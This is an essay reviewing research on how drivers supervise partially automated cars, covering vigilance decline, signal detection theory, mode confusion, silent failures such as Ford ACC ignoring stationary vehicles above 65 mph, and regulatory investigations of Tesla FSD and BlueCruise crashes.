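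Young and Stanton (2002), in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, propose that people's supply of attention shrinks when a task becomes too easy. Psychologists usually treat that supply as fixed, so that whatever one task doesn't use is available for another. If Young and Stanton are right, a driver with nothing to control might look straight at a hazard and have less attention to deal with it. Making drivers keep their eyes on the road would then solve only part of the problem, and the number of extra puzzles they can solve would be a poor guide to how well they would cope in an emergency. The theory is separate from the better-known finding that people's attention to rare events declines over time.

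All this weakens the argument in one respect, because watching for hazards was already partly a separate task before the car began to steer. An ACC driver has to keep glancing at the road to steer, which gives her a chance to notice a hazard, but whether she uses it is partly up to her. Still, having that chance every few seconds helps a lot. A driver who is daydreaming will have the brake lights in front of her eyes when they come on, unlike one who is watching a DVD.

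### Steering without thinking

Experienced drivers steer with little thought and may reach home unable to remember the last few bends. If so much of ordinary driving is already automatic, handing the steering to a machine might seem to change less than the argument assumes.

Godthelp, Blaauw and Milgram (1984), in *Supervisory Behaviour In Automobile Driving*, extended this idea to ordinary driving, which they modelled as a kind of supervision. In their model, a driver who can't see the road relies on an internal estimate of what the car is doing. The estimate becomes less certain the longer she goes without looking, and this uncertainty determines how long she can wait before looking again. The model predicted quite well how long drivers chose to go without seeing the road. On this view, drivers who steer for themselves already supervise the car with intermittent looks at the road, and automatic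 steering only lengthens the time they can spend between looks.

The model describes manual driving well, and it also shows what automatic steering removes. When a driver steers, her uncertainty about the car's position builds up within seconds and makes her look again without having to decide to. If she looks too late, the car drifts towards the line and she notices. With automatic steering, the car stays in its lane whether she looks or not. Her uncertainty is now about the traffic, and she can be wrong about that for a long time before it has any consequences.

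That is a better reason to call this a change in kind than any of the workload scores. Habit can keep a driver looking at the road as long as steering keeps triggering it. Once the car steers, she has to prompt herself to look, or something else has to prompt her.

Frequent interventions might keep drivers attentive. In the two simulator experiments that de Winter and colleagues published in 2016, drivers had to step in about once every three minutes, much more often than in most research of this kind. Drivers with both functions automated missed only 5 to 7% of the signals in a second task on the main screen, compared with 15% when they drove themselves. They also reacted quickly to a crossing pedestrian, a stop sign or a braking car. However, they often failed to notice when the automation switched itself off as the car crept towards a red light, because they were looking at the road and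 nothing there showed that they now had to stop the car themselves.

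## Knowing when the system will fail to act

In experiments that de Winter and colleagues published in 2016, the drivers who ran red lights had the lights in front of them but had not noticed that the car was no longer controlling its speed.

When a driver without assistance sees a red light, she brakes. A supervising driver also has to predict whether the car will brake and, if it doesn't seem to be braking, decide how much longer to wait before intervening. She can't tell what the car will do just by watching the road, so she predicts from her *mental model* of the system, which is her own idea of what it detects, how it responds and which situations it can't handle.

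The car's path becomes harder to predict when the system steers. A driver who is steering knows where the car is about to go because she is turning the wheel. According to *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, people look further ahead when the car steers itself, possibly because they lack this advance knowledge and need to see more of the road to work out where the car is heading.

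Drivers can see a hazard in good time and still act late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found no reliable difference between the two modes in how soon drivers first looked at hazards such as a pedestrian walking towards the road. But with Level 2 on, they braked or steered significantly later and had less time left before a collision. Most had acted ahead of the hazard when driving manually. Some of the delay presumably came from drivers waiting for the car to deal with the hazard.

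### One more second

At 74.7 mph, a car covers 33.4 metres every second. This is the speed at which a Ford using hands-free partial automation hit a stationary car in Texas in 2024, in one of the two crashes described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). (The NTSB is the American agency that investigates transport accidents.)

Suppose a driver at that speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Her stopping distance is

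33.4 × 1.5 + 33.4² / (2 × 7) ≈ 50 + 80 = 130 metres.

If she first waits one second to see whether her car will brake, she needs about 163 metres to stop. If the stopped car is 130 metres away when she sees it, she stops just short of it if she responds at once, hits it at about 48 mph if she waits one second, and hits it at about 68 mph if she waits two.

If the driver sees the stopped car from further away, say 250 metres, she has time to wait and see whether adaptive cruise control (ACC) brakes. But if ACC brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 186 metres to stop, so until she is that close, she can't tell from the lack of braking whether it will act. She has to start her own response by 130 metres, which leaves her 56 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to notice that ACC hasn't braked.

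Better brakes make it harder for the driver to know in time whether the system will act, because the system can safely start braking later. A system that could brake at 7 metres per second squared, with no reaction time, could safely start with 80 metres left. By then the driver is 50 metres past the point where she had to act. She can't wait to see whether such a system will respond, so she has to decide whether to act based on what she already believes about it.

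### A rule the owner's manual leaves out

Ford's ACC shows how hard it can be for drivers to know when a system will fail to act. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, ACC does not slow for stationary vehicles when the car is above 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected them. BlueCruise, which uses the same ACC, allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph.

Ford chose this rule deliberately. It told the NTSB that sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, particularly at the long distances that matter at high speed. It also said that braking suddenly for no reason endangers surrounding traffic.

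An example with invented numbers shows why this is a serious worry. Suppose a commuter passes 100 overhead signs and bridges a day and meets a vehicle stopped in her lane once a year. If the sensors mistook one structure in a thousand for a stopped vehicle, her car would brake unnecessarily every ten days, or about 36 times for each time it braked for a real one, and she would probably switch the system off.

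It is defensible for ACC to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, but leaving this rule out of the owner's manual is much harder to defend. The manual warns that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but it doesn't mention the rule. It also says that the car's separate emergency braking detects vehicles, moving or stationary, up to the car's top speed. Yet Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark.

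A driver won't easily learn the rule from experience either. It doesn't apply below 65 mph, so someone who meets a queue at 50 mph every evening may see her car slow for it each time. Ford also counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it moving. The rule therefore applies to a car that stopped before the sensors detected it, but not to one they detected while it was still rolling towards the back of a queue, and the two look the same to the driver.

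### Eyes on the object

One possible remedy is to tell drivers what the system can't do and keep reminding them to watch. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*.

In one study, drivers supervised automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes either.

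Victor and colleagues conclude that an important part of being engaged is understanding the need to act, and that drivers can lack this understanding even when they are looking at the threat or holding the wheel. They recommend that carmakers either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system needs an active driver.

The 28% figure combines results for a car and a bag, and a driver might reasonably decide to run over a bag. People on a test track may also assume that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous. Still, these drivers had recently been given instructions and had used the system for only half an hour, and more than a quarter of them didn't act in time to avoid something they were looking at. A camera that checks where a driver is looking probably couldn't have detected this failure.

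Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested a similar failure in a simulator. Of their 91 student participants, 26 supervised a Level 2 system and were told to correct any errors. During a drive of less than three minutes, the system steered straight at a fallen tree and then at a stalled motorcycle, without warning. Drivers had about five seconds to respond to the tree and two to respond to the motorcycle. Those supervising the automation more often failed to respond than those driving conventionally.

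In this experiment, keeping a hand on the wheel helped drivers respond, which seems to conflict with the test-track result. But Cabrall and colleagues had also given everyone a memory task on a separate laptop, so many drivers were looking away. A hand on the wheel may be more helpful to a driver who has only just looked up than to one who has been watching all along and expects the car to handle the situation.

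### When the system gives no sign

In a *silent failure*, the system does not act as it should and gives no warning. De Winter and colleagues' experiments show that drivers' responses to such failures depend heavily on whether they can see something that requires action.

In one simulator study, 24 people drove through a town. Twice on each drive with automated speed control, the system slowed the car to 11 km/h as it approached a red light, then switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction. At that speed, drivers had roughly four to six and a half seconds to brake. Eight of the 24 ran at least one red light when the system controlled speed for the whole drive, ten did when it controlled speed only around junctions, and four did when they drove without it. An information sheet had warned all of them that the automation might fail at any time.

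Every driver using automated speed control avoided the pedestrian or dog that walked into the road. In the second experiment, with 27 people, those using full automation braked 0.87 seconds after a stop sign appeared, about as fast as in manual driving (0.93 seconds). When the car in front braked hard, they responded in 1.01 seconds, compared with 1.53 in manual driving, though they were also following more closely and had less time to react. All five collisions with the car in front happened with adaptive cruise control alone.

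The red-light result exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the simulator, unlike a real car, had no display of whether the automation was on. A chime would also have helped.

A display or chime can't warn the driver of a hazard that the sensors haven't detected, as de Winter and colleagues point out. NHTSA is investigating such failures in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the regulator has evidence that FSD can fail to recognise that fog, glare or dust is obscuring its view, and knows of incidents in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

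*Mode confusion* is a mistaken belief about which state the system is in. A driver who thinks ACC is on when it is off will wait for it to brake when it can't. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) call acting on such a belief a "mode error" in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Drivers can also fail to realise that a system is on. In de Winter and colleagues' study, ten drivers did not notice that the car was steering itself around junctions, and most participants kept turning the wheel.

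A Mach-E driver has to keep track of several states. BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode, each with its own icon. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to hands-required mode. BlueCruise can also run with emergency braking switched off.

Drivers can accidentally turn a system off. Users of Tesla's systems interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described doing so by pressing too hard on the wheel while trying to prove that their hands were on it.

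### What drivers think they have bought

Drivers start forming a mental model of a system before they first use it. In slides on drivers' expectations of Level 2 cars, NHTSA distinguishes what people learn from test drives and ownership from what they learn beforehand from news reports, articles and blogs. The system's name presumably also shapes expectations, since a driver who has bought something called Autopilot or Full Self-Driving has some reason to expect a lot of it. Cabrall and colleagues note that people commonly overestimate what such cars can do, citing work by the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP among others.

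It is less clear how much of this the names cause. According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a California judge found in December 2025 that the name Full Self-Driving was contrary to fact. But the judge also held that the state did not have to show actual harm to consumers, so the ruling is poor evidence of what drivers believe. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving as it seeks approval in Europe.

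The new name is more accurate and may help a little, but probably not much, since explicit instructions failed to protect more than a quarter of the drivers on the test track. They had just spent half an hour in a car that did everything right, and that experience may well be more persuasive than any label.

### Supervising decisions

ACC and lane centring control the car's distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane, so the driver mainly checks those. Both usually go wrong gradually and visibly. FSD also chooses lanes, obeys signals and gives way at junctions, so the driver has to judge its decisions as well. A bad decision can look competent at first. For example, a car that is about to turn onto the wrong side of the road may be well centred, at a sensible speed and a safe distance from other road users.

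In October 2025, the American regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars into traffic violations by FSD. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Other reports describe cars turning into oncoming lanes, crossing double yellow lines, or going straight on from a turning lane.

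Since FSD depends on the driver's supervision, NHTSA decided to examine whether unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", that is, whether they happen too suddenly for even an attentive driver to prevent. This question rarely comes up with cruise control, which doesn't start manoeuvres of its own.

In some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped at the red light and then driven off before the light changed. A driver has good reason to relax once the car has stopped. Suppose it pulls away at 2 metres per second squared. If the driver realises at once that this is wrong, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops after about 3 metres. If she takes another second to check whether the light has changed, the car travels about 8 metres, which at many junctions puts it in the path of crossing traffic.

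The driver also has to choose the right correction, sometimes in the middle of a manoeuvre she didn't plan. Braking is nearly always right when ACC fails to slow for a queue. But if the car has started a turn across oncoming traffic, braking may leave it stranded there, and she may do better to steer back or to accelerate and finish the turn.

Knowing what the car is about to do would help the driver. Some owners complained that FSD gave no such warning, and NHTSA followed up in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that December. It asks for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including the car's planned actions, what it showed the driver, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then NHTSA had 80 reports and had added railway crossings to the investigation.

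NHTSA has not announced a conclusion. Tesla obtained an extension until February 2026 to reply, and in September 2026 Sina reported that the case was still at the preliminary stage, with no recall. Most of the reports are complaints from owners, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many junctions these cars crossed safely.

It is also uncertain why FSD runs red lights. According to Sina's article, a car that stops at a red light and then drives off has probably recognised the light and made a bad decision. But a Houston driver quoted by Carrier Management (2025) complained that FSD both ran red lights and stopped at green ones, which sounds more like a failure to recognise them. The difference matters because a driver who sees a red light on the car's screen may take it as a sign that the car will stay put, which would be a mistake if the fault lies in the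 decision.

A driver's knowledge of such a system can also go out of date. Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A local driver who had learned to distrust her car at that junction might not know that she is now partly wrong. The car's behaviour also depends on the settings she chooses. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) describes a "Mad Max" driving profile that ignores speed limits, though the driver who selects it remains responsible for the car.

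Driving examiners appear to expect this kind of understanding from drivers. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight Dutch assessors, who train examiners, in a car with a simulated Level 3 system for traffic jams, which was actually controlled by a hidden driver. The assessors generally kept watching even though they were free to look away. One of five themes in their comments was the need to understand why the system acts as it does, and the researchers conclude that examiners should judge the driver partly as a "systems manager". Eight experts on short drives aren't typical, but their responses suggest what good supervision looks like.

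### Fewer interventions, more predictions

Wider capability also leaves the driver less to do. With ACC and lane centring, she generally has to stop for a red light herself unless a car ahead is already stopping. If she meets ten red lights on her way to work, she has to act ten times, and on a bad day she may miss one. If the car handles 999 red lights out of 1,000, she has to act once in a hundred trips.

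But the driver didn't have to predict when she would need to make the ten interventions. She knew that the car wouldn't stop for a light, so she braked. With the more capable car, she has to intervene at only one light in 1,000, but she doesn't know which, so she has to be ready at all of them. A system with narrow abilities and an obvious limit can be easier to supervise than one that can do nearly everything, because the driver knows in advance what she has to do herself.

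A broader system may still be safer than a narrower one, because it may prevent more crashes than its errors cause. Tesla argues that it does. According to Sina, the company reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD, a lower rate than it gives for human drivers. Critics reply that many of those miles are on easy roads. Senator Markey's office (2026) has called Tesla's safety statistics misleading and warned that they may affect how drivers use the system.

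Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its driver together. When FSD starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, the trip counts as safe in the statistics.

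## Staying alert for rare events

A driver needs *vigilance* to catch the one red light in 1,000 that her car gets wrong. Psychologists use the term to mean paying attention for a long time to notice rare, unpredictable signals. They have studied it since the Second World War and found that people are rather bad at it.

Research on staying alert for rare events began with British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, recounts that the airmen missed more blips the longer they watched, though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock whose hand moved in single steps and occasionally made a double one. People watched it for two hours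 and had to spot the double steps.

In Mackworth's experiments, participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Other researchers have since found this decline, called the *vigilance decrement*, in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. Mackworth found that shorter watch periods, breaks and feedback all helped, and that amphetamines helped for a while.

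### What a missed signal can mean

A driver who doesn't react to a stopped car may not have noticed it, or may have noticed something but not thought it worth acting on. Researchers can distinguish these cases with *signal detection theory*, which takes into account how often people react when nothing is wrong.

If there is a hazard and the driver responds, that is a *hit*. If she responds when there is none, that is a *false alarm*. The theory assumes that every scene gives her some amount of evidence of a hazard. Hazards give more evidence than harmless scenes on average, but the two overlap, and she responds whenever the evidence passes a threshold, her *response criterion*. Her *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

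*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

Suppose a driver starts out detecting 90% of hazards and responding wrongly to 5% of harmless scenes. Her sensitivity is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. Half an hour later she detects only 75% of hazards. If her false alarms are still at 5%, her sensitivity has dropped to about 2.3, and she has become worse at telling hazards from harmless scenes. But if her false alarms have fallen to 1.2%, her sensitivity is still about 2.9. She can tell hazards from harmless scenes as well as before and has only become more reluctant to respond.

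| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (standard deviations above the average harmless scene) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Later, if she is less sensitive | 75% | 5% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Later, if she is more reluctant | 75% | 1.2% | 2.9 | 2.3 |

A fall in hits doesn't by itself show that anyone's perception has got worse. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, many of the declines found in the laboratory are shifts of criterion, meaning that people become less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity itself seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those in which signals are hard to make out or events come in quick succession.

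Becoming more reluctant can even be rational. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an observer makes the fewest errors by setting her criterion at

*d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*

where *p* is the share of events that are hazards. With a sensitivity of 2.9, this ideal observer catches 93% of hazards when half of all events are hazards, 67% when one in 20 is, and 18% when one in 1,000 is. She is never tired or bored. She misses most of the rare hazards because responding more readily would produce even more false alarms.

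Drivers don't regard the two errors as equally bad. Braking needlessly usually does little harm, while missing a lorry can be fatal, so a sensible driver will set a much lower threshold than this. But the calculation suggests why a more reliable system can make its remaining failures harder to catch. The test-track drivers who hit a car or a bag while looking straight at it, after half an hour of faultless automation, could presumably see it but may have set too high a threshold.

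### Forty minutes of watching

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people watch for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Detection fell steeply over the drive, and reactions slowed. A review, *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), lists the experiment as having 22 participants and 15 critical events, an average of one event every two minutes and 40 seconds.

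In a second study, 60 licensed drivers had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at junctions from those that had stopped dangerously, intruding into the driver's lane. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, the best success rate was about 88%.

Nobody drove manually in either experiment, so neither experiment can show that automation caused the decline. People also get worse at watching the road when they drive themselves. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024; published online in 2022) compared the two modes using the same 40-minute task.

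Other researchers disagree about what the study found. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) write in *Mind the road* that hits fell in both modes, but that only drivers with automation lost sensitivity and made more false alarms. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) write in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* that performance in manual mode did not change. The words "more severe" in the study's title fit the first account better.

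On both accounts, though, the drivers supervising automation became less able to tell hazards from harmless vehicles. A shift in criterion can't explain this, because people who become reluctant to respond make fewer false alarms, and these drivers made more. This is the best simulator evidence that handing over the controls harms vigilance in a way that a long drive alone does not.

Scanlon and colleagues' own experiment gave a milder result. Their 28 participants each did two one-hour night drives in a simulator. A parked car appeared every four to six seconds. Between 12 and 15% of these cars stuck out into the lane, and drivers had to press a button whenever they saw one that did. In one drive, the automation did everything else. In the other, which the researchers call manual, the simulator held the speed at 80 km/h while the driver steered against gusts of wind. The experiment therefore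 very nearly compares partial automation with cruise control.

Drivers responded correctly about 99% of the time both with automation and when steering themselves. With automation, they reacted a little faster for the first 20 minutes and then slowed to the same level as when steering, but none of the differences at particular times was statistically significant. An eye tracker showed that their eyes were closed two to three times as much with automation, and their brain activity had more of the alpha rhythm that accompanies disengagement. Yet they did not rate themselves significantly sleepier after the automated drive than after the one in which they steered.

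A study at Macquarie University in Sydney found a similar gap between how drivers felt and how they performed. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports that people drove about six kilometres in a simulator with and without automation. With automation, they rated their awareness of the situation higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both predictable ones, such as a vehicle with its indicators on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The article does not give the number of participants or the size of the delay. Six kilometres takes only a few minutes to drive, which is too short for much of a vigilance decrement, so something other than time on task probably slowed their reactions. They may have been waiting to see what the car would do.

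If drivers can't feel their own attention slipping, advice to take over when they feel tired won't help much.

### Too little to do, or too much?

Psychologists have two families of explanation for the vigilance decrement, and they recommend opposite remedies.

Underload theories hold that the watcher has too little to do, so her arousal sinks or her mind wanders. Young and Stanton's malleable attentional resources theory is also an underload theory. It predicts that attention shrinks in easy tasks, but this shrinking might appear within minutes and doesn't by itself explain a decline over an hour.

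Overload theories hold that an observer who has to keep judging whether each event is a signal, with no chance to rest, gradually exhausts her capacity to do it. Participants in the 2018 experiment rated their task as demanding and stressful, even though they were sitting still. In the 2019 study, detection was worse when vehicles appeared more often and in less predictable places, as one would expect if participants were overloaded.

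Mishler and Chen tested the two against each other in *Boring but Demanding*. They had 117 people, mostly students, watch a 45-minute video of a drive in which 1,350 vehicles came the other way, one every two seconds. Participants had to press the space bar whenever a vehicle crossed the centre line, which 68 vehicles did. One group did only this task. A second group also answered eight simple spoken questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third group answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

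Both sets of questions should help if underload is the problem, and do harm if overload is. The general questions helped a little, raising the average hit rate from 94.5 to 98.0%, but the questions about the road made no difference. Mishler and Chen conclude that both explanations are partly right, because any question makes the driver more alert, but one that she has to answer by looking around also competes with monitoring. This is plausible, though they arrived at it after seeing a result that neither theory had predicted.

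Across all three groups, the hit rate fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the drive to 93.8% in the last. Sensitivity dropped slightly and the criterion became stricter. Some of the change in criterion may have come from participants learning that hazards were rarer than in the practice session, where nearly 10% of vehicles crossed the line, compared with 5% in the drive itself.

In a study by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, 27 people did two ten-minute simulated drives, one with partial automation, past billboards showing the logos of well-known brands, and then took a surprise memory test. They were more likely to have looked at the billboards, and to recognise them later, when the car was driving itself. This is some evidence against the idea that attention shrinks when there is little to do, because drivers with less attention should remember less of what they passed. At least over ten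 minutes, these drivers seem to have had spare attention and used it to look at the billboards.

The clearest on-road evidence comes from the Netherlands. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2017), in *Driver Behavior and Workload in an On-road Automated Vehicle*, had 16 people drive a Tesla Model S on two motorways, the busy Amsterdam ring road and a quiet straight stretch near Lelystad, with Autopilot on and off. Half of them owned Teslas and half had never used such a system. (One owner refused to turn off adaptive cruise control for a manual drive.)

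Stapel and colleagues measured workload in two ways. The drivers rated it themselves, and they did a *detection response task*, in which they pressed a button attached to one finger each time they heard a tone, every three to five seconds. People tend to respond more slowly and miss more tones when driving takes more of their attention.

On the quiet road, the owners rated their workload at 32% of the scale when driving manually and 10% with Autopilot. But they responded to the tone about equally fast, in 372 milliseconds manually and 380 with Autopilot. Supervising felt much easier to them but did not free up any attention. The newcomers did not find driving with Autopilot any easier, and in heavy traffic they responded 79 milliseconds more slowly with it on.

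Stapel and colleagues interpret this to mean that careful monitoring can take as much attention as driving. This is evidence against underload, at least for drivers who monitor properly. But only 14 people provided usable response times, each stretch of driving lasted about ten minutes, and a safety instructor and two experimenters were in the car.

### New users on real roads

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, funded a larger study of the same kind. *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020), by researchers at the University of Utah, describes how 71 people, mostly new to partial automation, drove four makes of car on two interstate highways. The drivers had to respond to a vibration instead of a tone, and they responded more slowly and missed it more often with the automation on.

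The researchers regard this as good news, reasoning that if the drivers had less attention left for the vibration, they must have been giving more to the road. The drivers' brain activity supports this interpretation, since it showed less alpha rhythm under automation, the opposite of what Scanlon and colleagues later found in their simulator. The drivers also reported feeling more nervous and more excited, and more than 80% said they would not be comfortable using the system without watching it closely.

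Francesco Biondi, one of the researchers behind the billboard study, had earlier reached a more pessimistic conclusion using the same kind of task. He and his colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on real roads and recorded response times over eight consecutive periods. Responses deteriorated more over time with partial automation than in manual driving, which they interpreted as a greater vigilance decrement. Responses also differed between the cars and were slowest in the Volvo. The researchers attributed these differences to the design of the displays and controls.

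One team interprets a slow response as a sign that the driver is busy, and the other as a sign that the driver is becoming less alert. Both findings can be true, because the Utah researchers compared averages for whole drives and Biondi's team looked at the change within a drive. A new user might start out nervous and watchful and then become less alert. But response times alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because a driver concentrating hard on a lorry ahead and one who is half asleep will both be slow to press the button.

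Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, repeated the Utah experiment with 30 people who had never used partial automation. On their first day, the response task again suggested that they paid more attention to driving with the system on. After six to eight weeks with the car, this result had changed on the easier of the two roads. The brain recordings showed no loss of attention under automation.

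Strayer and colleagues also list three earlier on-road studies that found no effect of partial automation on brain activity, heart rate and how often drivers said their minds had wandered, respectively. The lead authors of the first two also worked on the 2020 study, so the three provide less independent support than they seem to. Still, simulator studies repeatedly find inattentive drivers, while studies of accompanied drives on real roads mostly don't. Strayer and colleagues suggest that people stay engaged on a real road because a mistake there can have serious consequences.

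### One hazard every 40 seconds

Mishler and Chen's participants had a hazard to report every 40 seconds on average, and Scanlon and colleagues' had one about as often. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one advanced system that, on real roads, required the driver to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 65 mph, that is once every two and a quarter to four hours, or at least 200 times less often than in the experiments. People detect signals less well when they are rarer, so supervision may be harder than the experiments suggest.

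In other respects, rare events are harder to detect in the laboratory than on the road. *Vigilance and Target Detection* identifies the rate of background events as probably the strongest influence on vigilance, and few drivers have to make a new judgement every two seconds. According to Scanlon and colleagues, each hazardous car in the 2018 experiment was visible for only a fifth of a second. In their own experiment the cars stayed in view for three and a half seconds, and drivers caught nearly all of them. A lorry stopped on a clear motorway is visible for longer than that. The steep declines in the early experiments therefore probably exaggerate how often a driver who is watching the road will fail to see something large and obvious. However, an experiment in which drivers catch nearly every hazard can't reveal a modest decline.

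Practice may protect drivers from some of the decline in vigilance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people's detection stayed steady once several hundred trials had made it automatic, and declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate effort. Experienced drivers react to brake lights automatically, but judging whether a car stopped at a red light is about to pull away too early takes deliberate thought, and few drivers have had hundreds of chances to practise it. If the experiment's result applies to driving, broader systems give drivers more of the kind of monitoring that gets worse over time.

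Pressing a button is an easier decision than taking over a car, because a mistaken press has no consequences. The participants in these experiments also knew which hazards to report, and never had to wonder whether the car would deal with one by itself.

The mismatch between classic vigilance experiments and driving is an old problem. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance for 18 features of the classic experiments, such as rare signals and a long watch. Tasks that consisted of normal driving shared only 36% of those features on average, and researchers reported how often the signals came for only 21% of these tasks. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that it is still largely unclear what vigilance means in real driving. Most of the studies they reviewed predate cars that steer themselves,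 but later experiments haven't settled the question.

The on-road studies have more realistic traffic, but their participants are less like ordinary drivers. Those in the AAA Foundation's 2020 study had thorough training, could not use their phones, and had a researcher in the passenger seat. Drivers in those conditions will watch the road if they can. The results show that new users can supervise attentively for a short drive, so inattention isn't inevitable, but they provide little evidence about what those users do when driving alone. A meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things when partial automation was on.

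The best-known evidence that drivers stay alert without an experimenter beside them is a 2019 MIT study by Lex Fridman and colleagues, which examined the moments when Tesla drivers disengaged Autopilot. Strayer and colleagues cite it among studies that used cameras to record people's own driving, which suggest that drivers keep monitoring the road safely with partial automation engaged. These drivers had no button to press and dealt with real problems.

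The MIT study is therefore a serious challenge to applying the results of the clock experiments directly to cars. But disengagements show only how drivers behaved when they took over. A driver who daydreams for ten minutes while Autopilot drives without trouble leaves no disengagement to examine. Having to intervene often may also keep drivers alert, as it seemed to in de Winter and colleagues' simulator. The 2019 result may not hold for a later system that goes hundreds of miles without needing correction.

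## What drivers do after weeks of use

Most vigilance experiments last an hour or less. After a month of using partial automation, a driver has had time to learn how it behaves, and has mostly learned that it works.

*Trust* is a driver's expectation that the system will handle its part of the driving. *Reliance* is what she does as a result, such as keeping her foot off the brake or answering a message, though a tired driver may also rely on a system she doesn't trust much. Reliance becomes *overreliance* when she depends on the system for more than it can do and checks it too little.

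Whether a behaviour is reliance or overreliance depends on the situation. A Mach-E driver who lets adaptive cruise control (ACC) slow the car behind a moving lorry is relying on it sensibly. She is overrelying on it if she does the same at 75 mph when approaching a stationary lorry, because ACC does not respond to stationary vehicles at that speed. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), the NTSB concluded in March 2026 that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise had contributed to the two fatal crashes it investigated.

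### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But the skill needed to take over fades without practice, and people find it hard to keep checking something that rarely goes wrong. More reliable automation therefore leaves the operator less prepared to take over.

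The loss of practice is probably less serious in cars with driver assistance than in control rooms, because most owners still do much of the driving. But they get very little practice at correcting the system's mistakes, and they also have little reason to check a system that makes few of them.

### What a five-second look teaches

At 110 km/h, a car travels 153 metres in five seconds. If the driver has to intervene once every 100 km, at unpredictable moments, the chance that she will have to do so while looking away for five seconds is 0.153 / 100, or about 0.15%. If she has to intervene once every 10,000 km, the chance is about 0.0015%.

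If she looks away like this 20 times a day with the first system, then about once a month she will be looking away when the car needs her to act, which may well teach her to look away less. With the second system, this will happen about once in nine years, and until then her experience will suggest that looking away is safe. That is nearly true for her alone, but if a million drivers do the same with the second system, about 300 of them a day will be looking away when the car needs them to act.

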